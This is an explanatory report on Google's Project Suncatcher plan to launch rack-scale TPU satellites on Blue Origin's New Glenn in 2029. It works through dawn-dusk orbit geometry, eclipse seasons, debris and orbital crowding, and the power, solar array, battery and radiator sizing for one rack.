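# Google's 2029 Suncatcher launch: the design of its rack-scale satellites and their sun-synchronous orbit

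## What Google announced and the terms needed to follow it

Project Suncatcher is a Google research program that aims to run artificial intelligence on solar-powered computers in orbit. On 19 November 2026, Google and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, announced a contract to launch several of the program's satellites. Blue Origin called it a launch services agreement, the space industry's term for a deal in which one company sells another a ride to orbit. The satellites will go up on a dedicated flight of the New Glenn rocket, which normally means that no other customer's cargo is aboard. Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) reports that the launch is planned for the first quarter of 2029 and that each satellite will hold about one data-center rack's worth of computing. The satellites will go into a sun-synchronous orbit, according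 to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), which summarizes Blue Origin's statement.

Travis Beals, who directs the project, made the announcement for Google. In *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, Beals (2026) called Suncatcher a "long-term moonshot", Google's usual word for research with a distant and uncertain payoff. The technical plan comes from Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), who proposed in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* fleets of satellites that carry Google's AI chips, fly close together and exchange data by laser, so that a whole group works as one computer. The main open question about the mission is how much of this design the 2029 flight will implement, and the companies have said little about it.

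### The chips, the rack and the rocket

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for the arithmetic in AI models, mostly the multiplication of large grids of numbers. Google uses TPUs for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. The two place different demands on a satellite because training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, whereas one machine can often handle inference by itself.

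A rack is a cabinet of servers, usually somewhat taller than a person, and a data center holds long rows of them. Google describes each satellite as having "roughly the capacity of a data center rack", according to a passage from the technology site Engadget reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Signs Deal With Blue Origin to Send Satellite Data Centers* (2026). Reuters also compares each satellite to a rack of servers. Neither description specifies a number of chips, and a rack full of AI chips can draw several times as much electricity as a rack of ordinary servers. A "rack-scale satellite" may not contain an actual cabinet, since its builder could spread the same circuit boards across a flat panel, where they would be easier to cool. On any reading, each satellite would carry far more computing hardware than the prototype Google launched in October 2026, in which Kitson (2026), in *Google readies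 for first of three launches to form orbital data centre*, counted four TPUs.

Low Earth orbit (LEO) covers altitudes up to about 2,000 km. A satellite there circles the planet in roughly one and a half to two hours. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues preferred LEO to higher orbits because launches cost less and signals reach the ground sooner. Heavy-lift rockets, such as New Glenn, are commonly defined as those that can put at least 20 tonnes into LEO.

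An inter-satellite link is a data connection between two satellites. Google plans to use optical links, in which a laser on one satellite shines through a small telescope at a receiver on the next, and rapid changes in the light carry the data. Optical fiber works on the same principle, but here the light crosses open space and both ends are moving, so engineers have to keep the beam on target. The light also spreads out and weakens with distance, which is why the satellites would fly so close together.

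### Why "sun-synchronous" is not yet "dawn-dusk"

A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, and its plane turns once a year to match Earth's motion around the Sun, so the orbit keeps a nearly fixed angle to the Sun through the seasons. That angle differs from one sun-synchronous orbit to another. Many Earth-imaging satellites use one that brings them over each place at the same hour of the morning, which keeps the shadows in their pictures comparable. Those satellites also pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, so a solar-powered computer on the same path would need heavy batteries or face regular interruptions.

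A dawn-dusk orbit is a sun-synchronous orbit whose plane lies close to the line between day and night. A satellite on it travels over places where the Sun is rising or setting, and it stays in sunlight most of the time. The 2025 design paper specifies a dawn-dusk orbit to make power generation nearly continuous. Accounts of the November 2026 announcement call the orbit only "sun-synchronous", though Reuters adds that it "provides near-continuous sunlight". Among low-altitude sun-synchronous orbits, that description fits little besides a dawn-dusk orbit. Google therefore very probably intends to use one in 2029, but this is an inference from a news agency's description.

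### What the companies left out

EconoTimes noted that Blue Origin did not disclose the number of satellites or the value of the deal. Even more technical information is missing. The table compares what Reuters and EconoTimes reported in November 2026 with the closest earlier fact about the project.

| Detail | Reported in November 2026 | Nearest earlier fact |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | "Several" | Two prototypes planned with the satellite company Planet |
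| Contract value | Undisclosed | None |
| Mass and electrical power | No figure | None; the 2025 design paper left satellite size open |
| Altitude | No figure | 650 km, an illustration in the 2025 design paper |
| TPU generation | Not stated | Trillium, the chip in Google's 2025 radiation tests |
| Satellite builder | Not stated | Planet, for the prototypes |
| Workloads | A general aim: to see whether solar power can support intensive computing | Machine learning, with training and inference both under study |
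| Laser links or flight as a cluster | Not stated | Both are central to the 2025 design paper |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. Physics and the known properties of computer hardware constrain mass, power and altitude, so an outsider can make useful estimates of them. Knowing the contract price and the builder's name would change few conclusions about the design.

The last row is different because a rocket that releases several satellites into the same orbit could be starting a linked cluster or delivering separate computers that happen to travel the same path. A linked cluster would test the idea that sets Google's plan apart, while separate computers would test power, cooling and chip endurance at a larger scale than the prototype and leave the cluster for later. Reuters reports that the mission aims to examine whether solar energy can support intensive computing in space, which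 a single unlinked satellite could do. That slightly favors the second reading, but a one-sentence summary in a news report is weak evidence about what a spacecraft will contain.

### From the 2025 plan to the New Glenn contract

Google announced the project on 4 November 2025 and released the design paper the same day. Google's *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025) presented the project as an attempt to work backward from a distant future in which satellites do computing on a massive scale. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked to space for energy because they expected AI's demand for electricity to keep growing. They cited an estimate that a solar panel in a suitable orbit receives up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. Engineers have proposed solar power stations in space for decades, but sending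 the power to Earth has been a major obstacle. Suncatcher avoids this by using the electricity in orbit and sending down only data.

The paper's intermediate goal was to show that a system in space can perform roughly as well as a data center on the ground. The paper divided the work into power generation, fast communication between chips, computing that tolerates radiation, heat management and a data link to ground stations. It said radio would be enough for the ground link in a pilot project, and lasers would follow because the atmosphere interferes with light.

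As a first step, Google announced a "learning mission" with Planet, which operates a fleet of Earth-imaging satellites, to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*, de Selding described Planet's role as a research and development contract for two small demonstration satellites, which adapt the company's new Owl design by extending its solar arrays. Planet was telling investors that orbital data centers were years away. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a similar timescale to Fox News in November 2025, in remarks quoted by Quartz (2026). He said that Google would send up "tiny racks of machines", test them and scale up from there, and that in "a decade or so" people would see this as a more normal way to build data centers.

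In May 2026 Quartz reported talks between Google and SpaceX about orbital data centers. By then SpaceX was pursuing its own orbital data center business and had asked regulators for permission to orbit up to one million satellites for it. According to New Space Economy, Blue Origin applied on 19 March 2026 to the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio, for a system of up to 51,600 data-center satellites called Project Sunrise. Google has therefore bought its heavy launch from a prospective competitor in Blue Origin, and would have done the same under a contract with SpaceX.

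The first prototype launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026, and Google plans to run experiments with it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Reuters reported that the satellite had made contact and was operating as expected. Engineers will use it to test whether the chips withstand launch forces, radiation and extreme temperatures, and to study cooling without air. Two days before the flight, Kitson called it the first of three launches, and may have been counting the second Planet prototype and a larger mission as the other two. EconoTimes observed that Blue Origin's announcement does not explain how the 2029 flight relates to the plan with Planet.

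The New Glenn contract followed on 19 November, about seven weeks after the prototype's launch and six months after an explosion on New Glenn's launchpad. The schedule looks tight. If the prototype's year of experiments ends in October 2027, Google would then have 15 to 18 months before the early 2029 launch window to absorb the results, finish the design, and build and test a satellite many times more powerful than the prototype. Google seems more likely to do much of the design work during the experiments, in which case late findings about radiation or cooling may be expensive to act on.

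### Many satellites or one large structure

Unlike Google, other designers have proposed what Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "monolithic" data centers. Each would be a single spacecraft much larger than any existing or planned rocket could carry in one piece. A series of launches would bring up the parts, and people or robots would join them in orbit.

The attraction of a single structure is that engineers can connect its AI chips with cables. Inside Google's data centers, the connections between TPUs used for training carry hundreds of gigabits per second for each chip. Commercial laser links between satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second in total. To split a computer across many satellites, engineers would have to close that gap with equipment that nobody has yet flown in such a formation. This is the only advantage of single-structure designs noted in the 2025 design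 paper's comparison of the two approaches.

An advocate of the large structure could also argue that parts bolted together cannot drift into one another, so the operator has no formation to maintain. Each small satellite in a swarm needs its own thrusters, radios, power electronics and flight computers, which add mass but do no AI computing. One large structure could share a single set, along with a common solar array and common radiators, the panels that shed heat. These are the natural arguments for building big, though they follow from the geometry and not from a published comparison.

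Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise three objections to a single large orbital data center. The first, and probably the most serious, is assembly. The International Space Station, the largest object ever assembled in orbit, took more than a decade of construction flights, and a data center that could compete with those on the ground would have to be far larger. Second, a huge structure is harder to steer away from debris. A small satellite can dodge alone, and if it fails, the operator loses only one unit. Third, a large frame must be stiff enough to hold together when it turns or maneuvers, which adds mass and complexity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argue that a modular design would let Google keep adding small satellites until the dawn-dusk band of low orbits held terawatts of computing.

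The disagreement is over which unsolved problem is easier, construction in orbit or fast laser links between satellites in close formation. Google's argument that the laser links are easier is qualitative, and the team that described the case for a single large structure had already decided against it. A compact cluster, such as the 81-satellite example in the design paper, can dodge debris more easily, one satellite at a time, but its satellites could hit each other, which is not a risk for a single structure.

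The 2029 mission illustrates a practical advantage of modular designs. A company can launch a handful of satellites on one rocket, learn from them and change the next batch, whereas a structure that needs assembly is of little use until much of it is in place. This may be partly why Google's competitors have also chosen many satellites over large structures. Project Sunrise would consist of separate satellites at altitudes between 500 and 1,800 km, and SpaceX's request was also for separate satellites.

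A large fleet need not be a tight cluster, however. Project Sunrise would send its data mainly over laser links through TeraWave, a Blue Origin communications network that also serves customers on the ground. Such a fleet suits jobs that fit inside one satellite, including a good deal of inference. In Google's 2025 plan, by contrast, chips on neighboring satellites would work together almost as closely as chips in the same building. The fewer chips each satellite holds, the more of the traffic between chips has to cross open space. The design paper left the number of TPUs per satellite to "economic and engineering considerations", and Google gave its first figure, about one rack, in the November 2026 announcement.

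## Orbit calculations: how a satellite stays in sunlight

Reuters described the 2029 orbit as one with "near-continuous sunlight", and geometry is enough to calculate how close to continuous that sunlight could be. The altitude is undisclosed, so this section uses the 650 km orbit that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used to illustrate a cluster. Orbital figures without a named source were calculated for this report and do not come from either company. They assume a circular orbit, a cylindrical shadow behind Earth and standard values for Earth's size and gravity.

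### How Earth's bulge turns the orbit

If Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane of a satellite's orbit would keep the same direction relative to the stars. The Sun, as seen from Earth, moves once around the sky in a year, so a plane that faced the Sun squarely in March would be edge-on to it by June. To keep facing the Sun, the plane has to turn eastward by 360° a year, or 0.986° a day. Thrusters could not sustain this turn, because it would require a velocity change of about 130 metres per second every day.

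Earth's shape does the job for free. The planet's radius is about 21 km greater at the equator than at the poles, and the extra belt of rock pulls a satellite slightly toward the equator from whichever hemisphere it is over. Over a whole orbit these pulls add up to a twist, which would tip a motionless hoop down toward the equator. An orbit behaves more like a spinning gyroscope. It keeps its tilt, and the twist makes its plane swing around Earth's axis, a motion called nodal precession. Physicists express the size of the bulge's effect as a coefficient, J2, which for Earth is 0.00108263. The rate at which the plane turns is

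precession rate = −(3/2) × J2 × (R/a)² × n × cos i

where R is Earth's equatorial radius, a is the radius of the orbit measured from Earth's center, n is the satellite's angular speed and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. The minus sign means that a satellite travelling eastward has a plane that drifts west. For the plane to turn east with the Sun, cos i must be negative, which requires an inclination of more than 90°. Every sun-synchronous satellite therefore travels slightly westward, against Earth's rotation.

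At an altitude of 650 km, a is 7,028 km. Kepler's third law, T = 2π√(a³/μ), with Earth's gravitational constant μ at 398,600 km³/s², gives a period of 97.7 minutes, so the satellite moves through about 5,305° a day. The right side of the precession formula, without cos i, is then 7.09° a day. The orbital plane must turn 0.986° a day in the opposite direction, so cos i is −0.139 and the inclination is 98.0°, which is 8° more than that of a polar orbit.

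The bulge's influence weakens with height, so higher orbits need a larger inclination. The formula gives 97.4° at 500 km and 103.7° at 1,800 km. These figures agree with Blue Origin's application for Project Sunrise, which Tom's Hardware quotes as giving inclinations of 97 to 104 degrees for that range of altitudes.

Precession keeps the orbital plane at a steady angle to the Sun, but the time of launch sets that angle. For a dawn-dusk orbit, the rocket has to lift off when its launch site is near the line between day and night, or the satellites need a long maneuver afterward.

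### The eclipse season

Engineers measure an orbit's exposure to the Sun by its beta angle (β), the angle between the orbital plane and the direction of the Sun. At β = 90°, the plane is perpendicular to the Sun's direction and the satellite never enters Earth's shadow, while at β = 0°, the Sun lies in the plane and the satellite passes through the shadow on every orbit.

A dawn-dusk orbit does not hold β at 90° all year. The orbital plane is tilted 8° from Earth's axis, as the precession formula requires, and the axis itself tilts 23.4° toward the Sun at one solstice and away from it at the other. At one solstice the two tilts add up to 31.4°, which lowers β to 58.6°. At the other they partly cancel, and β is 74.6°.

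A satellite escapes the shadow as long as sin β is greater than R/a. At 650 km, R/a is 0.908, so the limit is a β of 65.2°. The orbit is safely above it at one solstice and falls below it around the other. When β is under the limit, the share of each orbit spent in shadow is

eclipse share = (1/π) × arccos[√(1 − (R/a)²) / cos β]

At the worst solstice, the eclipse lasts 19.7 minutes, or 20% of the orbit. The Sun is far enough north or south to cause eclipses for only about three months of the year. The satellites' direction of travel determines which solstice has the eclipses. The eclipse season runs from early May to early August if they cross the equator northbound at dusk, and from early November to early February if they cross it northbound at dawn. Google has not said which direction it will use.

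| Altitude | Period | Inclination | Longest eclipse | Eclipse season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 95 min | 97.4° | 23 min | about 100 days |
| 650 km | 98 min | 98.0° | 20 min | about 90 days |
| 800 km | 101 min | 98.6° | 17 min | about 75 days |
| 1,000 km | 105 min | 99.5° | 13 min | about 55 days |
| 1,200 km | 109 min | 100.4° | 9 min | about 35 days |
| 1,400 km | 114 min | 101.4° | none | none |

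A satellite would need an altitude of at least about 1,390 km, higher than any Google has described, to stay in sunlight all year. Eclipses return above roughly 3,300 km, well outside low Earth orbit, because the orbit's tilt past the poles grows faster than Earth's shadow narrows.

A dawn-dusk satellite at 650 km spends about 4% of the year in shadow, so switching off the TPUs during every eclipse would reduce its computing by only about 4%. But the roughly 1,300 eclipses all come in a single season, and the hardware cools during each one and warms up again afterward. The satellite needs a battery anyway to power its radios and flight computer during eclipses, and it would need a much larger one to keep the TPUs running.

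A sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon and midnight has the same altitude, period and inclination as the dawn-dusk orbit, but its β, the angle between the orbital plane and the direction of the Sun, stays within about 3° of zero. The satellite is in shadow for 35 minutes of every 98-minute orbit, about 5,400 times a year, and is in sunlight only 64% of the time.

A crossing time an hour away from six o'clock would lengthen the longest eclipse at 650 km from about 20 minutes to 23, and the eclipse season from three months to four. A modest launch error or slow drift would therefore reduce the satellite's power only slightly.

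### Testing the eightfold solar claim

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues claim that a panel in orbit receives up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. They cite a US database of solar radiation for this, but they don't name a site or give a figure for the ground.

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1.361 kW per square metre, the value the design paper uses elsewhere. Over the 8,766 hours of a year, a panel that always faces the Sun would collect 11,930 kWh per square metre if there were no eclipses, and about 11,450 kWh with the eclipses of a 650 km dawn-dusk orbit.

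For the ratio to be eight, the panel on the ground must receive about 1,430 kWh per square metre a year, an ordinary amount close to what a panel lying flat receives in New England. The table compares the orbital figure with assumed, rounded values typical of several kinds of ground site.

| Panel on the ground | Yearly sunlight (kWh/m²) | Orbit's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, cloudy northern Europe | 1,200 | 9.5 times |
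| Flat, New England | 1,430 | 8.0 times |
| Fixed and tilted, central United States | 1,800 | 6.4 times |
| Fixed and tilted, desert Southwest | 2,400 | 4.8 times |
| Turning to follow the Sun, desert Southwest | 3,200 | 3.6 times |

Google's figure is therefore fair for an average mid-latitude site and a little low for a cloudy one. But it is a poor basis for an energy company's decision, because the company can build its solar farm somewhere sunny. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts the advantage over a good ground site at roughly three to five times, which agrees with the last two rows.

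Orbit also provides steadier power, which a comparison of yearly energy leaves out. Desert panels stop producing every night, so a data center that ran on them alone would need batteries for twelve hours or more, while one in orbit has to cover 20 minutes of darkness during one season of the year. However, a data center on the ground can draw on wind, gas or nuclear power through the grid when the Sun is down. The eightfold figure is of little use for comparing costs, because sunlight is free in both places. In practice, it means that a satellite needs between an eighth and a quarter of the panel area needed on the ground, but its panels have to be launched on a rocket.

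### Radiation, drag and delay

Google probably chose 650 km rather than about 1,400 km, where eclipses disappear, mainly because of radiation. The inner Van Allen belt, a zone of fast protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field, becomes much more intense above about 1,000 km. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated a dose of about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year for their orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum. A satellite at 1,400 km would avoid about three months of short eclipses a year, but it would need more shielding or would wear out sooner. Even at 650 km, a near-polar orbit exposes the satellites to some radiation. Near the poles, Earth's magnetic field gives less protection from solar particles and cosmic rays, and over the South Atlantic the inner belt dips low enough for the satellites to pass through its edge.

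Air is roughly ten times denser at 500 km than at 650 km, and its density at any given height varies by a similar factor over the Sun's eleven-year cycle. Satellites launched in early 2029 should arrive near the quiet part of the cycle, when the air is thin and holding altitude takes little fuel. A dawn-dusk orbit also reduces drag, which could matter a good deal for a satellite that is mostly solar panel. The Sun is to the side of the satellite's path, so panels that face it travel nearly edge-on through the air, though they tilt by up to 31° at the worst solstice. On a noon-midnight orbit, Sun-facing panels would meet the air broadside twice per orbit.

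The orbit does more harm to communication. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that it will increase delays to some places on the ground. A dawn-dusk satellite at 650 km is above the horizon of a station on the equator only within about 1 hour 40 minutes of 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. local time. At noon, the station is a quarter of the way around the world from the orbital plane, so even a perfect relay would need 34 milliseconds each way, compared with 2 milliseconds from a satellite overhead. Stations near the poles have much more frequent contact because nearly every orbit passes within view.

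A 34-millisecond delay hardly matters to a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer. The main difficulty is the gaps in contact, which the other companies planning orbital data centers intend to close with relays. *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026) found that the US applications shared a plan to send most data by laser through existing or planned communications constellations. Google has not announced such an arrangement for 2029. A few polar ground stations could be enough for a test mission if its jobs can wait for the next pass.

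### Debris and disposal

At 500 km, air drag usually brings a dead satellite down within several years. At 800 km it can take a century or longer, and above 1,000 km it may take a thousand years. The 650 km example falls in between, and the time there depends on the satellite's shape and on solar activity. Wide, light panels would bring the satellite down sooner, especially if it tumbled.

The Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule in 2022 that gives satellites in low Earth orbit at most five years after their mission to come down. Drag alone may not bring a satellite down from 650 km in that time. The satellite needs working thrusters and a reserve of fuel at the end of its life, and it cannot use the thrusters if its flight computer or power system has failed. A lower orbit would make disposal nearly automatic, but the satellite would have somewhat longer eclipses and need more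 fuel to stay up.

Christensen and Shi of the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the sustainable use of space, argue that rules written for single satellites are inadequate for very large fleets. They use the examples of a 99% success rate for disposal and a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision per satellite. At that disposal rate, the 81 satellites of Google's example cluster would leave about one dead satellite in orbit. The 51,600 satellites of Project Sunrise would leave about 500 and have about 50 collisions, while a million satellites would leave about 10,000 and have about 1,000 collisions. By this measure, "several" satellites in 2029 would add almost nothing to the problem. They may still face debris from other operators, and they would risk hitting one another if they fly as a cluster.

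### Sharing the day-night line

Google is one of many companies that want this orbit. Scientific American calls the path along the boundary between day and night the most sought-after for orbital data centers. Christensen and Shi's May 2026 table lists 88,000 satellites planned by the start-up Starcloud in dawn-dusk orbits between 600 and 850 km, and 20,000 planned by another start-up, Cowboy Space, between 700 and 1,000 km. Earth had just over 15,000 active satellites at the time.

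Blue Origin, Google's supplier for the 2029 launch, is also planning a dawn-dusk constellation, Project Sunrise. The American Astronomical Society (2026) noted in its comments to the FCC that the constellation has a nominal crossing time of 06:00. Its altitude range includes Google's example altitude of 650 km, so Blue Origin's satellites might become the nearest ones to Google's. Each orbital plane would hold about 300 to 1,000 satellites, which at 650 km would follow one another at intervals of about 45 to 150 km.

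SpaceX's plan is larger and further along. Its January 2026 application for a million satellites covered altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, with some satellites in sun-synchronous orbits and some at an inclination of 30 degrees (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November, six days after Google's announcement. The approval covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km and satellites 70 to 75 m in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Even the highest of those orbits would have an eclipse season, with up to 13 minutes of shadow per circuit. The FCC had been more hesitant about such altitudes earlier in the year. SatNews (2026) reported in January that the agency had put off a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 km.

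The danger depends on the satellites' direction as well as their number. Smith (2026) points out in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that satellites can follow the day-night line in either direction, northbound at dawn or northbound at dusk. At any one altitude, the two streams cross almost head-on over the equator. At 650 km their closing speed would be about 15 km per second, so they would have to fly at different heights or keep to a strict timetable. Satellites in the same stream and plane move at nearly the same velocity, so they have much more time to react. The band could hold far more traffic if all operators agreed on one direction, but none of the rules described in these filings would require them to.

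SpaceX (2026) told the FCC that it was working directly with NASA on disposal, debris and collision risks. NASA has also raised a hazard that is especially relevant to Google's design. In comments on Starcloud's application, quoted by Christensen and Shi, it warned that laser links between satellites could spoil other spacecraft's observations, damage sensitive detectors and blind star trackers, the cameras a spacecraft uses to find its orientation. Google's short links would concentrate the light within a small cluster, which should reduce the risk to other spacecraft, but any light that misses its receiver would travel beyond the cluster.

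Crowding is unlikely to affect the 2029 mission much. Smith lists the FCC's deadlines for Starmind: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by November 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Satellites launched in early 2029 that lasted the five years assumed in the design paper would finish in 2034, before SpaceX must have more than one satellite in orbit. However, SpaceX may move much faster than the deadlines require, and some companies hope to begin launching in 2027.

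The longer-term plan depends more on how many satellites the orbit can hold. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the dawn-dusk band to have room for terawatts of computing. If each satellite supplied 100 kW, one terawatt would take ten million satellites, ten times as many as in Starmind. Reaching a terawatt would require either much larger satellites or far denser traffic than any regulator has yet approved.

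## Sizing calculations: power, heat and mass for one rack

The 100 kW per satellite in that terawatt estimate is a rough allowance for one rack of Google's chips and the spacecraft that carries it. Google's engineers have described their data-center racks in some detail. A rack's power largely determines how much solar panel and radiator a satellite needs, which we can use to estimate its mass. Figures below without a named source are calculated from stated assumptions.

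### What a TPU rack holds

The usual figure of 64 chips per rack is right for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU that Google introduced in 2025. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a slide deck by a Google engineer, describes the Ironwood rack as a 4 × 4 × 4 block of chips. A "superpod", the largest group of directly connected Ironwood chips, has 144 of these racks. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 9,216 chips per superpod, or 64 per rack.

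The number of chips in a rack follows from the wiring. Each chip connects to six neighbors, as if the chips sat in a three-dimensional grid. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cube gives such a grid the most bandwidth between its two halves, which left a choice between 64 chips and 512. Electrical cables offered the best value inside a rack, and 64 chips fit in one rack along with 16 host computers, the ordinary servers that each feed data to four TPUs. A block of 512 chips would have needed several racks.

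*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an outside analysis of the hardware, lists the rest of the rack's contents: a network switch, power supplies and backup batteries. A satellite could omit some of this. For example, its solar array supplies direct current, so it does not need the rectifiers that convert alternating current from the grid. But Makhija's slides show that an Ironwood rack also depends on separate racks that distribute coolant and others that switch the optical fibers between racks. A satellite has to carry its own cooling system, so it needs more hardware than the computing rack alone.

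The rack's 64 Ironwood chips have 192 GiB of memory each, or about 12 TiB in total. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives the size of a trillion-parameter language model as perhaps 2 TB. A single satellite could therefore run such a model with memory left over and without a laser link to any other satellite. This makes it more plausible that the 2029 satellites will work as separate computers.

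Not every current TPU rack holds 64 chips. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a superpod of the newer TPU 8t, Google's eighth-generation training chip, has 9,600 chips in 300 racks, or 32 per rack. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8i, the inference chip of the same generation. Its basic group is also 32 chips, though the article does not equate a group with a rack. The number per rack may soon rise, since Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* advertises a coming version, the TPU 8i Max, that "fits twice the silicon within the existing rack footprint".

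### From rack power to an example satellite

Google has given no power figure for a single rack, but it has said that 9,216 Ironwood chips use nearly 10 MW, according to insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025). This works out at almost 1.1 kW per chip and up to 69 kW per rack. The processor site XPU.pub also inferred about 1 kW per chip. It is unclear from the statement whether the 10 MW includes the host computers. If it does not, 16 hosts at an assumed 0.5 to 1 kW each would bring the rack to roughly 77 to 85 kW.

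The example satellite used here therefore has 64 TPUs and 100 kW of electrical power. It is an illustration, not Google's design. The 15 to 30 kW that the rack doesn't need is for power-conversion losses and for running the pumps, radios, thrusters and any laser terminals.

A rack in 2029 could draw a very different amount of power. Figures from Jouppi and colleagues imply that rated power per chip rose by about 80% between the TPU v5p of 2023 and Ironwood, so a future rack of 64 chips might well need more than 100 kW. On the other hand, Gupta and Mugazambi say that the eighth generation does up to twice as much computing per watt as Ironwood. If the TPU 8t achieves the full doubling, its 32-chip rack would draw between 24 and 47 kW, depending on which number format Google used for the comparison. Google also has to choose the chip well before launch, which favors one already in production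 by about 2027. The array, battery and radiator sizes below are proportional to power, so a 50 kW satellite would need half as much of each as a 100 kW one.

### The solar array

To estimate the power of existing satellites, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed sunlight of 1.361 kW per square metre, solar cells that convert 22% of it to electricity, and cells that cover 90% of the panel. The same factors give the area that the example satellite needs:

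array area = 100 kW ÷ (1.361 kW/m² × 0.22 × 0.90) = 371 m²

This is about 1.4 times the area of a tennis court. For comparison, outside analysts estimate that the Starlink v2 mini, a 575 kg SpaceX internet satellite, has about 105 square metres of solar panel, which would produce about 28 kW under the 2025 design paper's assumptions. The example satellite needs three and a half times as much panel area and power.

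Better cells would shrink the array. Gaalema and colleagues give a figure of 407 W per square metre for the newest arrays on the International Space Station, which would cut the area to 246 square metres. They price those arrays at $50 to $100 per watt, or $5 million to $10 million for 100 kW, and the silicon cells they expect on the next Starlink model at $10 to $30 per watt. They acknowledge that these prices are very rough, but the difference suggests that Google could afford the expensive cells for several experimental satellites and would probably avoid them for a fleet of thousands.

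An area of 371 square metres does not allow for aging. If radiation and wear reduced the cells' output by an assumed 3% each year, the array would have to be about 16% larger at launch to deliver 100 kW after five years. The array must also turn to follow the Sun, because one fixed parallel to the orbital plane would lose up to 15% of its output during the eclipse season.

### A battery for the eclipses, or slower chips

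The longest eclipse at 650 km lasts about 20 minutes, during which a 100 kW load uses 33 kWh. Lithium-ion cells wear out faster the more deeply they discharge, and the satellite would go through about 1,300 eclipses a year. To use no more than half the battery's capacity each time, it would need 67 kWh of cells. The battery would weigh about 450 kg, assuming 150 Wh per kilogram for a finished battery.

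Keeping the chips at full power throughout the worst orbits would take a larger array as well as the large battery, because a battery only moves energy from one part of the orbit to another. In those orbits, a 100 kW array in sunlight for 80% of the time supplies an average of 80 kW, whatever the size of the battery, so the satellite would need a 125 kW array of about 465 square metres. If Google instead accepted the 4% loss of computing from idling the chips in the dark, and kept 10 kW for the flight computer, radios, heaters and memory, the battery would weigh about 45 kg on the same assumptions. For an experimental mission, the small battery looks like a much better choice, unless the purpose is to show uninterrupted service.

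Google's racks already have the controls to reduce power during an eclipse. Makhija describes a system that caps a rack's power within 15 milliseconds and can hold the cap for two minutes at a time. Eclipses are predictable to the second, so software could save a job's progress and slow the chips beforehand.

Training also causes sudden swings in power demand, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, report that large training jobs can change a data center's load by megawatts within seconds or even milliseconds. One rack's load would swing by tens of kilowatts, and a satellite has no electricity grid to absorb the change. Even a satellite that idles through eclipses therefore needs a battery or capacitors that can deliver high power in short bursts, and software that smooths the load. Google has developed such software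 for its data centers.

### How heat gets from a chip to space

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and only a little leaves the satellite as radio waves or laser light. The example satellite therefore has to shed close to 100 kW of heat continuously.

In a data center, heat passes from the chip through a thin layer of conducting material into a metal cold plate, and water flowing through the plate carries it away. Each tray of four Ironwood chips has a valve that adjusts the flow. In their design paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose heat pipes and radiators for the satellites. A heat pipe is a sealed tube containing a little liquid and a wick. The liquid boils at the hot end, the vapor travels to the cold end and condenses there, and the wick draws the liquid back. The researchers prefer passive devices of this kind to pumps because they have no moving parts.

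A common ammonia heat pipe can carry perhaps a few hundred watts over a metre, and less over a longer distance, so a satellite with the whole rack in one box would need hundreds of pipes or a pumped loop. Spreading the circuit boards over a wider area would shorten the pipes but lengthen the data cables.

Engineers would also need another way to cool the parts that fans cool on the ground. A diagram by Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy shows heat leaving the Ironwood rack in air and liquid. ServeTheHome reports that the TPU 8t is the first TPU system with liquid cooling for its optical transceivers. In a vacuum, every memory module, network card and voltage regulator needs a solid path to carry its heat to a cold surface. The host computers may therefore need more redesign than the TPUs, which already have cold plates.

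### The size of the radiator

The last step, from the radiator to space, follows the Stefan-Boltzmann law. Each square metre of surface emits

heat = ε × σ × T⁴

where ε is the emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 60°C (333 K) and an emissivity of 0.9, one side emits 629 W per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so 100 kW takes about 80 square metres of panel. Gaalema and colleagues obtain the same value per side.

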